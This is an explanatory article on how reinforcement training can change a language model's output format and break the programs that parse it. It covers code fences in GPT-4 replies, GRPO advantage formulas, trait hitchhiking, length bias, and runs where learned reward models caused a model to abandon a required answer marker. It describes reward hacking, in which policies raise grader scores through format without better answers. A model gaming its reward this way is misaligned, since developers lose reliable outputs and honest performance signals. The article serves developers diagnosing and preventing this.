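# Reward hacking through output format: how training can change a model's style and break the programs that read it

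## What an output contract is, and how training can break one

A program is often the first to process a language model's output. It may run the text as code, load it as data or search it for the next action to take, and each use requires the text to be in a particular form. An output contract is the set of requirements that a program places on the form of a model's output: its syntax, fields, answer markers, length and language. Training can cause a model to break this contract even when its answers stay as good as they were. One way this happens is reward hacking through format. Developers train models by scoring their answers and making the high-scoring kind more likely, so if the score depends partly on how an answer looks, training can raise the score by changing only the format.

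An early and much-disputed case of a format change breaking programs comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou of Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley. One of the paper's tests compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the 50 newest easy problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises with an automatic judge. The prompt asked for the code only, and the researchers submitted each reply to the judge unedited. The judge accepted 52% of the March version's replies and 10% of the June version's.

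The June version had started to wrap its programs in a code fence, which marks code in Markdown, a notation for formatting text. The fence is a line with three backticks and the word "python" above the code, and three more backticks below. A chat window displays the fenced code in a box, but Python rejects the fence as a syntax error. After Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code, the judge accepted 70% of the June replies. March stayed at 52% because that version had followed the instruction and added nothing to its code. So 35 of the 50 June programs were correct, and 30 of those failed only because of the added text. On a test this small, chance may explain some of the rise from 26 correct programs to 35, but the fall from 26 to 5 is too large to be chance. GPT-3.5, the older model, dropped from 22% to 2% as delivered, but went from 46% to 48% after the same cleaning.

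Another of their tests asked for a yes or no in square brackets, and GPT-4's compliance fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June. The June version still used the brackets but had begun to capitalise the word inside them. Few people would notice the change, but it breaks any program that compares the reply with a lower-case "yes".

The same update improved the results of a different program. Chen and colleagues also ran an agent built with LangChain, a software library that connects language models to tools, on questions that need facts from several sources. The agent required every reply to follow a fixed pattern, an action in square brackets followed by text. When it used GPT-4, its final answers matched the reference exactly 1.2% of the time in March and 37.8% in June. In one case they examined, the March version gave the right answer (two people were both Democrats) but not in the required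 pattern, so the agent could not parse the reply and returned an error message. The researchers did not count such cases, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from format and how much from better answers.

Some headlines presented the first version of the paper as evidence that ChatGPT was getting dumber. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that people had mistaken a change of behaviour for a loss of ability. They argued that a model acquires its abilities in a long, expensive first phase of training that companies do not repeat, and that the cheaper fine-tuning companies regularly do afterwards changes how and when those abilities show. The coding test in the first version of the paper had counted only whether replies ran as delivered and had not checked the code inside them. In the mathematics test, the models had to say whether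 each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so most of the apparent collapse was a change of default guess.

The later test, with the extra text removed, supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the code, since it showed that the June version had lost none of its ability to write the programs. Yet they granted that software built on a model can break when the model's behaviour shifts, even if the ability survives. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) added that slightly different prompts would bring the ability out again, which helps a developer who has noticed the problem.

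Many developers had no reason to look for a change. According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), applications that called the model by its plain name, "gpt-4", would move to the June version automatically on 27 June, while those that named the March version explicitly would keep it. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of faults in software built on language models, still includes calling a model by a name that can point to different versions over time, because a program's behaviour can change with no edit to its code. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) thought the lack of release notes might be a bigger story than the model's supposed decline.

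OpenAI never published the cause of the June change. In July the company acknowledged that a new version may do worse on some tasks, but it didn't mention code fences. A spokesperson declined to comment on the study for Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Chen and colleagues guessed that the fences were meant to make code display properly in user interfaces. If so, the change may have been deliberate. The case shows the damage a format change can do, but it isn't evidence that a reward caused the change.

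### The answer and its form

Suppose an accounting program sends a model the text of an invoice and asks for the amount due. It expects the reply in JSON, a standard notation for data that puts names and values between braces:

```
{"total": 118.50, "currency": "EUR"}
```

The contract is that the whole reply must be valid JSON with nothing before or after it, that both fields must be present under exactly these names, that the total must be a number and that the currency must be a three-letter code. Content is what the answer says, namely that the invoice is for 118.50 euros. Format is whatever can change while the answer stays the same. A reply can go wrong in either without going wrong in the other:

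| Reply | Meets the contract | Content is right |
|---|---|---|
| `{"currency": "EUR", "total": 118.50}` | yes | yes |
| The correct object inside a code fence | no | yes |
| `{"total": "118.50 euros", "currency": "EUR"}` | no | yes |
| `{"total": 181.50, "currency": "EUR"}` | yes | no |

The third reply is valid JSON but still breaks the contract, because its total is a string of characters and the program needs a number to add up. The fourth is the most dangerous, because the program will accept it and pay the wrong sum. The contract pass rate is the share of outputs that meet the contract, whether or not they are correct. It is 50% for these four replies, although 75% have the right content. LeetCode's judge combines the two measures by accepting a reply only if both the form and the program are right, which made its 10% easy to misread.

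Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, use a wider term, "production contract", for all the rules that a company sets for a model's behaviour, including correctness and security as well as form. The narrower term, which covers only form, is more useful for tracing format failures. Separating form from content is easy for a JSON field but takes judgement for an essay. Cutting an explanation from 300 words to 200 may change only its form, but cutting it to 20 will lose some of what it explained. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training with human judgements, goes further and argues that style is bound up with the information itself.

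### How training scores an answer

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually fine-tune it on example answers so that it responds to questions. Preference training comes next. In the standard recipe that Lambert describes, people compare answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any new answer a numerical score. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

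The model under training is the policy, and each answer or episode sampled from it during training is a rollout. The grader is whatever assigns the reward. It can be a reward model, an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade answers) or a verifier (a program that checks an answer against a reference, a test or a rule). A mathematics verifier usually needs an extractor, the code that finds the final answer in the model's text, for instance by looking for a number after the word "Answer". If the extractor looks only there, a correct solution that ends another way gets no reward. So even a verifier meant to measure only correctness has an output contract, which may differ from the one the eventual reader of the output needs.

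Preference training changes the format of a model's answers. Lambert prints two replies to a question about reinforcement learning from human feedback, from two stages of the same 70-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3. Before preference training, the model answered in four plain paragraphs. Afterwards, it gave similar information in numbered points with bold labels, followed by separate lists of applications and challenges. This is a single illustrative example, but Lambert reports that researchers have repeatedly found that added structure and length are associated with the answers people prefer. A program built to read plain paragraphs may fail on the second reply, even though a reader in a chat window may well prefer it.

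One widely used way of turning scores into changes of the model is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the policy produces a group of $G$ rollouts, and the grader gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. (The DeepSeek team used 64 rollouts per question.) The advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

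$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. With a verifier, the reward is often 1 or 0. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, uses a reward of 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. If four of eight rollouts are correct, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so correct rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. If only one is correct, it gets about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each.

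Advantages depend only on differences in reward within the group. When all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt does not change the policy. Dividing by the standard deviation also has a drawback, as Lambert explains, because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts score alike. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out this division. In the basic method, every token (a word or a piece of one) in a rollout receives the same advantage, so the formula cannot credit the digits of a correct total without also crediting the code fence around them.

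GRPO as first published also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of the model. The penalty restrains all drift, including drift in format. Lambert notes that many developers who train reasoning models now switch it off.

Reward hacking means scoring high on the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. In the invoice case, suppose the reward model was trained on choices people made in a chat window, where an object in a box under a friendly sentence looks better than a bare line of braces. A policy that adds the box and the sentence scores higher but reads invoices no better than before, and the accounting program can no longer load its replies. Real graders do score one format above another when the content is the same, and researchers can measure these format preferences.

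### Wanted, harmless and breaking changes

Designers may also use training to change a model's output format on purpose. OpenAI fine-tuned the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the same model that spoiled code-only replies with fences, to keep a different contract. When a request called for an outside function, the model was meant to recognise this and reply with JSON that fitted the function's description. In November 2023 OpenAI reported that a new version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had improved by 38% on internal tests of format following, such as producing JSON and two similar notations, XML and YAML.

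Other format changes do no harm. The June version of GPT-4 also put a few more comments into its programs, but Python ignores comments. Only the fences, which appeared in the same replies, broke anything. A chat window would have made good use of them, so whether a format change is wanted, harmless or breaking depends on who or what reads the output. Knowing that a change is breaking doesn't show that reward hacking caused it. A model can also break a contract after a change in its example answers or in the software that serves it, and a policy can hack a reward through format without affecting any downstream program.

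Newer models still break contracts. Chishti and colleagues gave 25 prompts to seven of Anthropic's Claude models by hand, three to five times each. Database and authentication code was fairly consistent across models, but structured JSON output varied more. Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra object of metadata, and Haiku 3.5 added explanations to replies that were supposed to contain only code. The researchers used a web interface that doesn't show exact version numbers, so their results illustrate the problem more than they measure it.

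Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured the effect on a larger scale. They ran 300 prompts from IFBench, a test of how precisely models follow instructions, 50 times each on successive OpenAI models. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score fell from 64.6% to 60.7% under strict checking. It fell by only 0.04 points under loose checking, which repeats the test after a fixed set of surface clean-ups to the reply. Almost the whole decline was therefore in exact compliance with the requested form. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, the score fell by 4.1 points with the same upgrade, but the extractor hardly ever failed to find an answer, so the loss was in the answers themselves. The two drops are nearly the same size, so a developer who saw only the headline scores could not have known that cleaning up the replies would recover the first drop but not the second.

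## Why optimisation often changes format before content

A model that already writes some of its answers as lists can easily learn to write more of them that way, but a model that almost never solves a hard problem has few successes to learn from. If lists appear in a third of rollouts and a correct answer appears in one of a thousand, training has many examples of lists to reinforce and almost none of the correct answer.

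Take any trait that a rollout either has or lacks, such as being a list or being correct. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts with the trait, and let $D$ be their average reward minus the average reward of the other rollouts. If the others earn $R_0$ on average, the policy's average reward is $J = R_0 + pD$. Training cannot set $p$ directly. It adjusts numbers inside the model, and the simplest stand-in for them is a single number, the trait's log-odds $\theta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 when $p$ is one half and falls or rises without limit as $p$ nears 0 or 1. A small increase in $\theta$ raises $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so

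$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)D$$

This slope is the gradient, and ordinary training moves $\theta$ in proportion to it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half and close to zero when a trait is very rare or almost universal.

Suppose that 30% of a policy's answers to a hard problem are lists and that one answer in a thousand is correct. The grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and adds 0.1 points for a list because of a slight bias towards that format. The gradient for lists is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.021. For correctness it is 0.001 × 0.999 × 1, or about 0.001. Training therefore initially pushes the policy towards lists about 21 times as strongly as towards correct answers, although a correct answer earns ten times as many points as the list format.

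The head start lasts a long time. If each training step moves $\theta$ by exactly the gradient, and the two traits develop separately, lists go from 30% to 90% of the answers in about 170 steps. By then, correct answers have risen only from 0.1% to 0.12%. They reach 50% after a little over 1,000 steps and 90% only about 13 steps later. A developer would see the style change early and the accuracy stay flat for most of the run before it jumped.

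Small samples widen the gap. In GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt, about 94% of groups would contain both lists and other formats, but fewer than 1% would contain a correct answer. In nearly every group, only format would separate high rewards from low ones. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a small format preference can produce the same advantages as a large one. If three of eight wrong answers are lists, the lists get an advantage of +1.29 and the others −0.77, whether the bonus for a list is 0.1 or 1.

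*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) derives the same product by comparing successful rollouts with all rollouts. A feature's frequency among successful rollouts exceeds its frequency among all rollouts by $p(1-p)$ times the difference in success rate between rollouts with and without it, divided by the overall success rate. The two frequencies therefore differ only if the policy sometimes produces the feature and the reward differs between rollouts with and without it.

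The calculation assumes that each trait can change independently. In a real model, the same parameters affect many traits, so training towards lists can also change how often the answers are right. $D$ also changes as the model improves. Format tends to change first on hard problems, where the model rarely succeeds. On a problem that the model already solves half the time, the gradient for correctness is 0.25, about 12 times the gradient for lists, so correctness changes first.

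### Where training ends up

The starting speeds do not settle where a long run will finish. That also depends on the penalty for drifting from the reference copy of the model, if the developers use one. Its size is a strength $b$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a single trait that starts at $p_0$, the pull of the reward and the pull of the penalty balance when the log-odds have risen by $D/b$, which means

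$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\, e^{D/b}$$

In the invoice example, suppose 5% of the replies put the JSON in a code fence under a friendly sentence, the grader scores those replies 0.2 higher on average, and $b$ is 0.05. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of a fenced reply by $e^4$, or about 55, which raises the share of fenced replies from 5% to about 74%. If nothing else goes wrong, the contract pass rate falls from 95% to 26%, even though the totals the model extracts from the invoices don't change.

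Only the ratio of $D$ to $b$ matters here. A format preference of 0.02, which a developer could easily miss in a handful of comparisons, leads to the same 74% if the penalty is also a tenth as strong. With no penalty, the fenced reply can reach 100% in this calculation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* why developers of reasoning models often omit the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which a reward model is accurate, but a rule-based verifier does not lose accuracy when the text changes. That argument applies to the correctness of the answer, but not to the parts of an output contract that the verifier never checks.

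The same formula shows why content can overtake format. The correct answer starts at one in a thousand, but with $D = 1$ and $b = 0.05$ its odds are multiplied by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, so almost every answer ends up correct. The list format, with $D = 0.1$, goes from 30% to only 76%. The starting share strongly affects the speed of the change, but a large enough reward difference eventually outweighs it.

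This requires the policy to produce some correct answers, because multiplying odds of zero leaves them at zero. Liu and colleagues make the same point about training in practice, where a model that never reaches a right answer gets no reward signal to improve it. In a run of ordinary length, very rare correct answers provide almost no signal either. The formula describes a balance that training approaches over time, so a developer who stops early may ship a model with a completely different format and almost the same accuracy. The formula is exact only if the reward depends only on the trait in question.

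The research group Geodesic explored the same tension between a head start and a higher reward in a toy model. The policy can fail a task, solve it faithfully, or use a hack. The faithful solution works on 80% of tasks, while the hack earns the reward every time. When the two started out equally likely, training led to the hack. When the hack started out rare, the policy learned the faithful solution first but switched to the hack after enough further training. Geodesic cautions that the toy model is an aid to intuition and doesn't prove that language models behave this way.

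### A contract that the reward leaves out

In the invoice case, the reward had no term for valid JSON, and the grader gave higher scores to fenced replies, which the contract forbids, so the only pressure on the format was towards breaking the contract. If the grader also deducted 0.3 for a reply that the program could not load, $D$ for the fenced reply would be −0.1 instead of +0.2, and its share would shrink from 5% to 0.7%. Without such a term, the model keeps following a contract only if compliance happens to go along with what the grader rewards, or if a penalty on all drift prevents the format from changing.

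A format can spread even when the grader is blind to it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Let $s$ be the amount of a trait in an answer, and let $\omega$ be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For a trait that depends only on the prompt and the answer, the change in its average level is

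$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

The trait spreads if answers that have it tend to gain probability, whatever the reason. If the step changes each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage, the covariance for a yes-or-no trait is $p(1-p)D$ times the step size, so the earlier calculation is a special case. $D$ includes every difference in reward between answers with and without the trait, even differences the trait does not cause. If answers in code fences are more often correct, training for correctness spreads code fences, even when the extractor removes them before checking the answer.

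Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They made a trait correlate with answer quality but kept it out of the reward. Training raised the trait when the correlation was positive and lowered it when the correlation was negative. They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in the prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the tests, and the equation closely tracked the change throughout. The runs lasted only 100 updates on a very small model, and following a suggestion affects content rather than format. But the equation does not distinguish between the two kinds of trait, so the same reasoning applies to format.

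Training can also change a model's format when two formats earn the same reward. Suppose a verifier accepts both "yes" and "Yes" as correct, while the program that will later read the output accepts only "yes". Both forms have the same advantage $A$ over the average answer, but training reinforces the more common form more often. In Geodesic's toy model, if the two forms have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, then $\log(p_1/p_2)$ grows at the rate $A(p_1 - p_2)$, so the more common form becomes relatively more common until no wrong answers remain and $A$ reaches zero. If the two forms start out equally likely, the policy may by chance produce one more often in the first few steps, so repeated runs of the same recipe can end with different formats. Geodesic acknowledges that some of this depends on how the toy model represents probabilities. A training rule that multiplied each answer's probability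 by a factor that depends only on its advantage would keep the ratio fixed, except for the effects of chance.

Other theories look for the sources of the pressure that makes a trait spread. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research draws a causal graph of how a pattern of behaviour leads to reward, and combines it with the model's initial leanings. In its example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, so a format that the reward model scores highly could raise the total without any more tests passing. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper is mainly about misaligned behaviour, but developers face the same question when a model adds a code fence nobody asked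 for.

### How one format took over in a controlled experiment

Researchers seldom know exactly what data a commercial model was trained on in its first phase of training, so they cannot easily trace a format back to its source. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on mathematical documents and collections of solved problems. Each collection had a recognisable format: TinyGSM's solutions were Python programs, OpenMathInstruct1 used a different style of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 explained its solutions in ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Most runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO.

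A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three collections began with a mixture of formats. During the first pass over the training problems, it switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format, and its accuracy rose most in the same period. With a stronger KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001), the model still gave some answers in ordinary language and reached similar accuracy. Converging on one format also made the model slightly less likely, by the end of training, to find the correct answer at least once in 64 attempts, although the most common of its 64 answers was right about 5% more often than before.

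Models sometimes converged on a format that was not the most common one at the start. One model began with 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but converged on TinyGSM's. The simple formula can explain this, since $p(1-p)$ is about 0.24 for the first share and 0.20 for the second, close enough for the difference in accuracy to determine which format takes over.

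That explanation cannot account for the next run. Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the early training, from four passes to eight. The starting shares were similar and TinyGSM answers were again more accurate at first, but the model converged on OpenMathInstruct1. It ended up less accurate than the four-pass model and got worse near the end of training, which the researchers called a failure of the method. The starting numbers also did not predict the result for the 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three collections. It moved to ordinary language, its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM at the start, but finished more accurate than the smaller model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to solve problems in ordinary language. If so, the result depended on how much accuracy could improve within each format, which a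 measurement taken before training would miss.

These formats differ in more than style, because working out a sum in Python is a different method from working it out in prose. A model previously trained only on TinyGSM gives a cleaner example of a change in format. During reward training, it settled on one kind of quotation mark around the description at the top of each program. The choice had no effect on the program's result. Training also improved accuracy. The billion-parameter model that had learned from all three collections rose from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, a harder set of problems that the researchers had not used for this training. Training may not always narrow a model to one format. In *Select and Improve* (2026), training on rewards led the model to use different strategies from its early data for different problems.

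*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks for the same pattern inside models. It tracks how reinforcement learning, or training on rewards, changes a model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can match to a recognisable property of the text. The changes were small, gradual and concentrated in formatting features in the model's late layers. Strengthening these features by hand recovered about 80% of the gain from training. This is consistent with the idea that training often brings out an ability the model already has by moving the model into a format where that ability works.

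Liu and colleagues found an example of this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 33.1% across five mathematics tests when given only the question. When they wrapped the question in the fixed text used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the score dropped to 7.9%. Reinforcement learning could then raise it to about 40%, a gain of about 32 points, but leaving out the wrapper would have recovered about 25 of those points without any training.

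### When the training formula favours a style

Even a grader with no format preference can leave a model with a new style, because the formula that turns rewards into updates can treat styles differently. Liu and colleagues traced one such effect to a division in GRPO. For each rollout, the method averages over the tokens, so that a rollout with advantage $A_i$ and length $|o_i|$ gives each of its tokens a weight of

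$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

Suppose one of eight rollouts is correct, so each wrong one has an advantage of −0.38. One wrong answer has 100 tokens and another has 1,000. Dividing the advantage by length gives each token of the short answer a weight of −0.0038 and each token of the long one −0.00038. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so training pushes the short answer down ten times as hard as the long one, although both earned a reward of 0. Over many updates, wrong answers tend to become longer. Correct answers tend to become shorter, because their advantage is positive and a shorter answer gets a larger push per token. Hard problems produce mostly wrong answers, so the pressure towards length can be stronger on those problems.

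DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, which many researchers took as a sign that its reasoning was developing. Liu and colleagues argued that the division by length may account for part of the growth. They trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model with standard GRPO and with their variant, Dr. GRPO, whose changes include dropping the division by length. Under standard GRPO, the answers kept getting longer even when the reward had nearly stopped improving. Under Dr. GRPO, answer length did not grow out of control, wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter, and the model reasoned about as well.

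The problem is older than GRPO. PPO's published formula doesn't divide by answer length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five popular open-source implementations they checked do. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from the first phase of training, where it does no harm because every block of text has the same length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the link between this division and longer outputs, using a different training method. Models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than models trained only on correct ones, as expected from the formula, because the pressure towards length comes from the incorrect answers.

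*What Broke & Why* (2026) identifies the division by length as a likely cause when answers grow longer while accuracy stays the same, and notes that removing it takes a very small code change. Longer answers can break the format a program expects. If a system cuts off every output at a fixed number of tokens, a JSON object that comes after a long explanation may lose its closing brace, and the program will reject it.

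### Whether "hacking" is the right word

Reward hacking does not require a policy to look for a loophole, although the word "hacking" suggests that it does. The quantity $p(1-p)D$ does not depend on any search, intention or awareness of the grader. A policy that starts wrapping its JSON in code fences may have produced a few fenced replies by chance and received higher scores for them.

Reward hacking, as defined earlier, doesn't require intent either. The fenced invoice replies fit the definition because they get more reward even though their totals are no more accurate. In *Echo Chamber*, however, the reward was for correct answers, and in most runs the models gave more of them. The format also changed, but it would be misleading to call that hacking, since the training mostly worked as its designers intended.

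Soubki and colleagues propose the term "hitchhiking" for the spread or decline of a trait that the reward does not explicitly target. The term does not imply blame, which suits a change that nobody planned or noticed. But as they define it, it is broad enough to cover faults that a developer would need to repair in different ways. One is a code fence that happens to accompany correct answers. Another is the extra length that comes from GRPO's division, where the reward does not favour one wrong answer over another.

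The term "hacking" is more useful if reserved for cases where the grader rewards the format itself. A developer can check for this by changing only the format of an answer and scoring it again. If the score rises, the grader is at fault and further training will probably exploit the preference, whether or not the model represents it as a trick. If the score stays the same, the cause may be a correlation with correct answers, a tie or the training formula, and a developer who treated the change as hacking could spend weeks repairing a working grader.

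## Writing the contract down, testing it and enforcing it

A developer can recognise a broken contract only if someone has written the contract down. That work starts with a list of everything and everyone that will read the model's output. Suppose the company with the invoice reader also uses the model to answer staff in a chat window, to talk to callers through a speech system and to start payments through a tool, which is a function the model can call. Each of these needs something different from the text:

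| Reader | What it requires | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting program | One JSON object with the agreed fields and nothing around it | Parse the whole reply as it arrived, then check names and types |
| Payment tool | The name of a real function and arguments of the right types | Compare the call with the tool's description and run it in a copy that moves no money |
| Chat window | Markdown that the window can display | Render the reply and search for unclosed fences and stray symbols |
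| Speech system | Short, plain sentences | Search for Markdown, tables and web addresses, and count the words |
| Member of staff | The right language and a readable length | Detect the language and count the words |

Some of these requirements conflict. A code fence suits the chat window but breaks the accounting program, and the speech system may read the backticks aloud. Writing a separate contract for each reader is safer than looking for one format that suits them all.

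The invoice reader's contract needs four kinds of check. A parser can check the syntax, and a program can check the field names and types against a schema, which is a machine-readable description of them. A third check must parse the complete reply to confirm that it contains only the object, because code that searches for the first brace will skip a friendly opening sentence. Each field must also have the meaning that the accounting program assumes. If an invoice shows 100.00 before tax and 118.50 after, both numbers fit the schema, so the contract has to define which one is the "total". A program can catch some errors of meaning, for instance by checking that the line items and the tax add up to the total.

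The settings of the checking software are part of the contract too. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) analysed 3,997 attempts by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models to produce JSON for a three-step question-answering program. The program checked the replies with Pydantic, a Python library, in its default mode, which converts types where it can and ignores extra fields. That mode would accept a total written as the string "118.50" instead of a number, although a stricter program further along might reject it.

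Verma's results also show that a contract can itself cause failures. One rule required identifiers to start with a lower-case letter. For an entity whose name was a street address, a GPT-5.6 model returned "888_7th_avenue", which is faithful to the name but breaks the rule, and the task included no instructions for rewriting such a name. GPT-4o mini failed to complete only one run, in which it kept breaking a rule that the prompt had left out. Some length limits were slightly too tight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 15.7% of its attempts, and in 18 of the 28 failures a text ran over its length limit. Some notes had 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250. When Verma checked the same outputs against looser limits, the failure rate dropped to 5.6%. The limits should stay if the database has no room for longer texts, but if a developer merely picked round numbers, that choice caused most of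 these failures.

### Reporting pass rate and accuracy together

Suppose that before training, 90% of a model's outputs meet the contract and 60% of those are correct, so 54% of all outputs are usable. After training, 65% meet the contract and 70% of those are correct, so only 45.5% are usable. A developer who measured accuracy only on outputs that met the contract would report a ten-point gain, even though the share of usable outputs had fallen by 8.5 points.

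Measuring accuracy on all outputs, whatever their form, doesn't solve the problem if the developer still reports it separately from the pass rate. With a pass rate of 90% and an overall accuracy of 60%, the usable share could be anywhere from 50% to 60%, depending on how far the failures overlap. With a pass rate of 65% and an accuracy of 70%, it could be from 35% to 65%. Because these ranges overlap, the developer can't tell from the separate figures whether training helped. Checking form and content on the same output and counting all four combinations solves this.

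### How three training runs lost an answer marker

The marker that an extractor looks for is a small part of a contract, but a model that stops writing it can lose its entire test score. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. They compared RLAR, a system in which an AI agent finds or writes a suitable grader for each prompt, with several fixed graders. Each run used GRPO for 80 steps.

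The mathematics came from two collections with different markers. Prompts from GSM8K, the set of school problems, asked for "####" before the final answer. Prompts from Hendrycks MATH, a harder collection, asked for the answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame. Training used 1,500 problems from each. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved after training with each grader:

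| Grader in training | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-8B, MATH | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.99 | 19.80 | 60.50 | 49.80 |
| Skywork reward model (Llama) | 0.00 | 35.80 | 11.30 | 47.60 |
| Skywork reward model (Qwen) | 0.00 | 67.00 | 16.15 | 46.60 |
| Seed-X reward model | 0.00 | 72.60 | 1.21 | 42.20 |
| GPT-5 as LLM judge | 91.96 | 56.20 | 71.95 | 43.20 |
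| Rules (matching final number) | 95.30 | 53.80 | 42.38 | 40.00 |
| RLAR | 93.70 | 59.80 | 73.61 | 54.60 |

With each of the three learned reward models, Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K fell to exactly zero while its score on the harder problems rose. Feng and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policies had begun to use `\boxed{}` everywhere. The change of marker is a convincing explanation, because a model that can solve 72.6% of the harder problems is unlikely to have lost all ability to do school arithmetic. But the inspection doesn't show how many of the GSM8K answers were right. Rescoring them with an extractor that accepts both `\boxed{}` and the marker GSM8K expects would show how much of the drop came from the change of marker and how much, if any, came from lost ability.

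The average over all the tests hid the failure because gains elsewhere more than made up for the zero. That average rose in all three runs, from 29.12 to between 29.25 and 35.14. A separate contract pass rate for each type of prompt would have shown the problem at once.

Feng and colleagues call this format hacking. In its narrower sense, the term applies only if the reward models scored a boxed answer above the same answer after "####". If they scored both the same, the reward gave the policy no incentive to keep two markers, and a habit learned on one dataset could spread to the other. Qwen3-8B received no reward unless its reasoning was between the proper tags, but the runs with learned reward models had no such rule for "####".

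Training with a language model as the grader can also preserve a marker. Qwen3-8B scored 91.96 on GSM8K when GPT-5 graded its answers using the prompt and a reference answer, close to the 95.30 it scored when a rule matched the final number. But the answers from the GPT-5 run were about twice as long on average across the tests as those from the rule-based run, which would matter if the contract limited length.

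The marker alone explains the Llama results less well. The three reward models sharply lowered Llama's GSM8K score, but they also lowered its score on MATH, where `\boxed{}` was the right marker. Rewarding only the correct number also reduced both scores, to 42.38 and 40.00. The Seed-X run looks like a wider breakdown, because the model solved no LeetCode problems and its translations scored zero on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama may have had little left to gain from this kind of training.

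### Does training for reasoning weaken obedience?

The reward for solving a mathematics problem usually doesn't depend on whether the model follows instructions such as "use no commas" or "give exactly three bullet points". *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a test of whether models still follow such instructions. It has 420 problems, each with one to three instructions that a program can check. Qwen3-14B did best of the 23 reasoning models tested, but it followed every instruction in only 50.71% of the prompts.

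That figure describes models from early 2025 and doesn't show whether training made them worse at following instructions. To test this, Fu and colleagues trained four small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics in three ways: by imitating a stronger model's long solutions, by imitation followed by reinforcement learning, and by reinforcement learning alone. Instruction-following scores fell in all twelve cases. Reinforcement learning alone lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 15.95% to 10.48%, while its average mathematics score rose from 13.59 to 28.39. Imitation alone lowered the instruction-following score more, to 7.86%. Some of the other declines are too small to mean much by themselves. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, reinforcement learning alone changed the result on just two of the 420 prompts.

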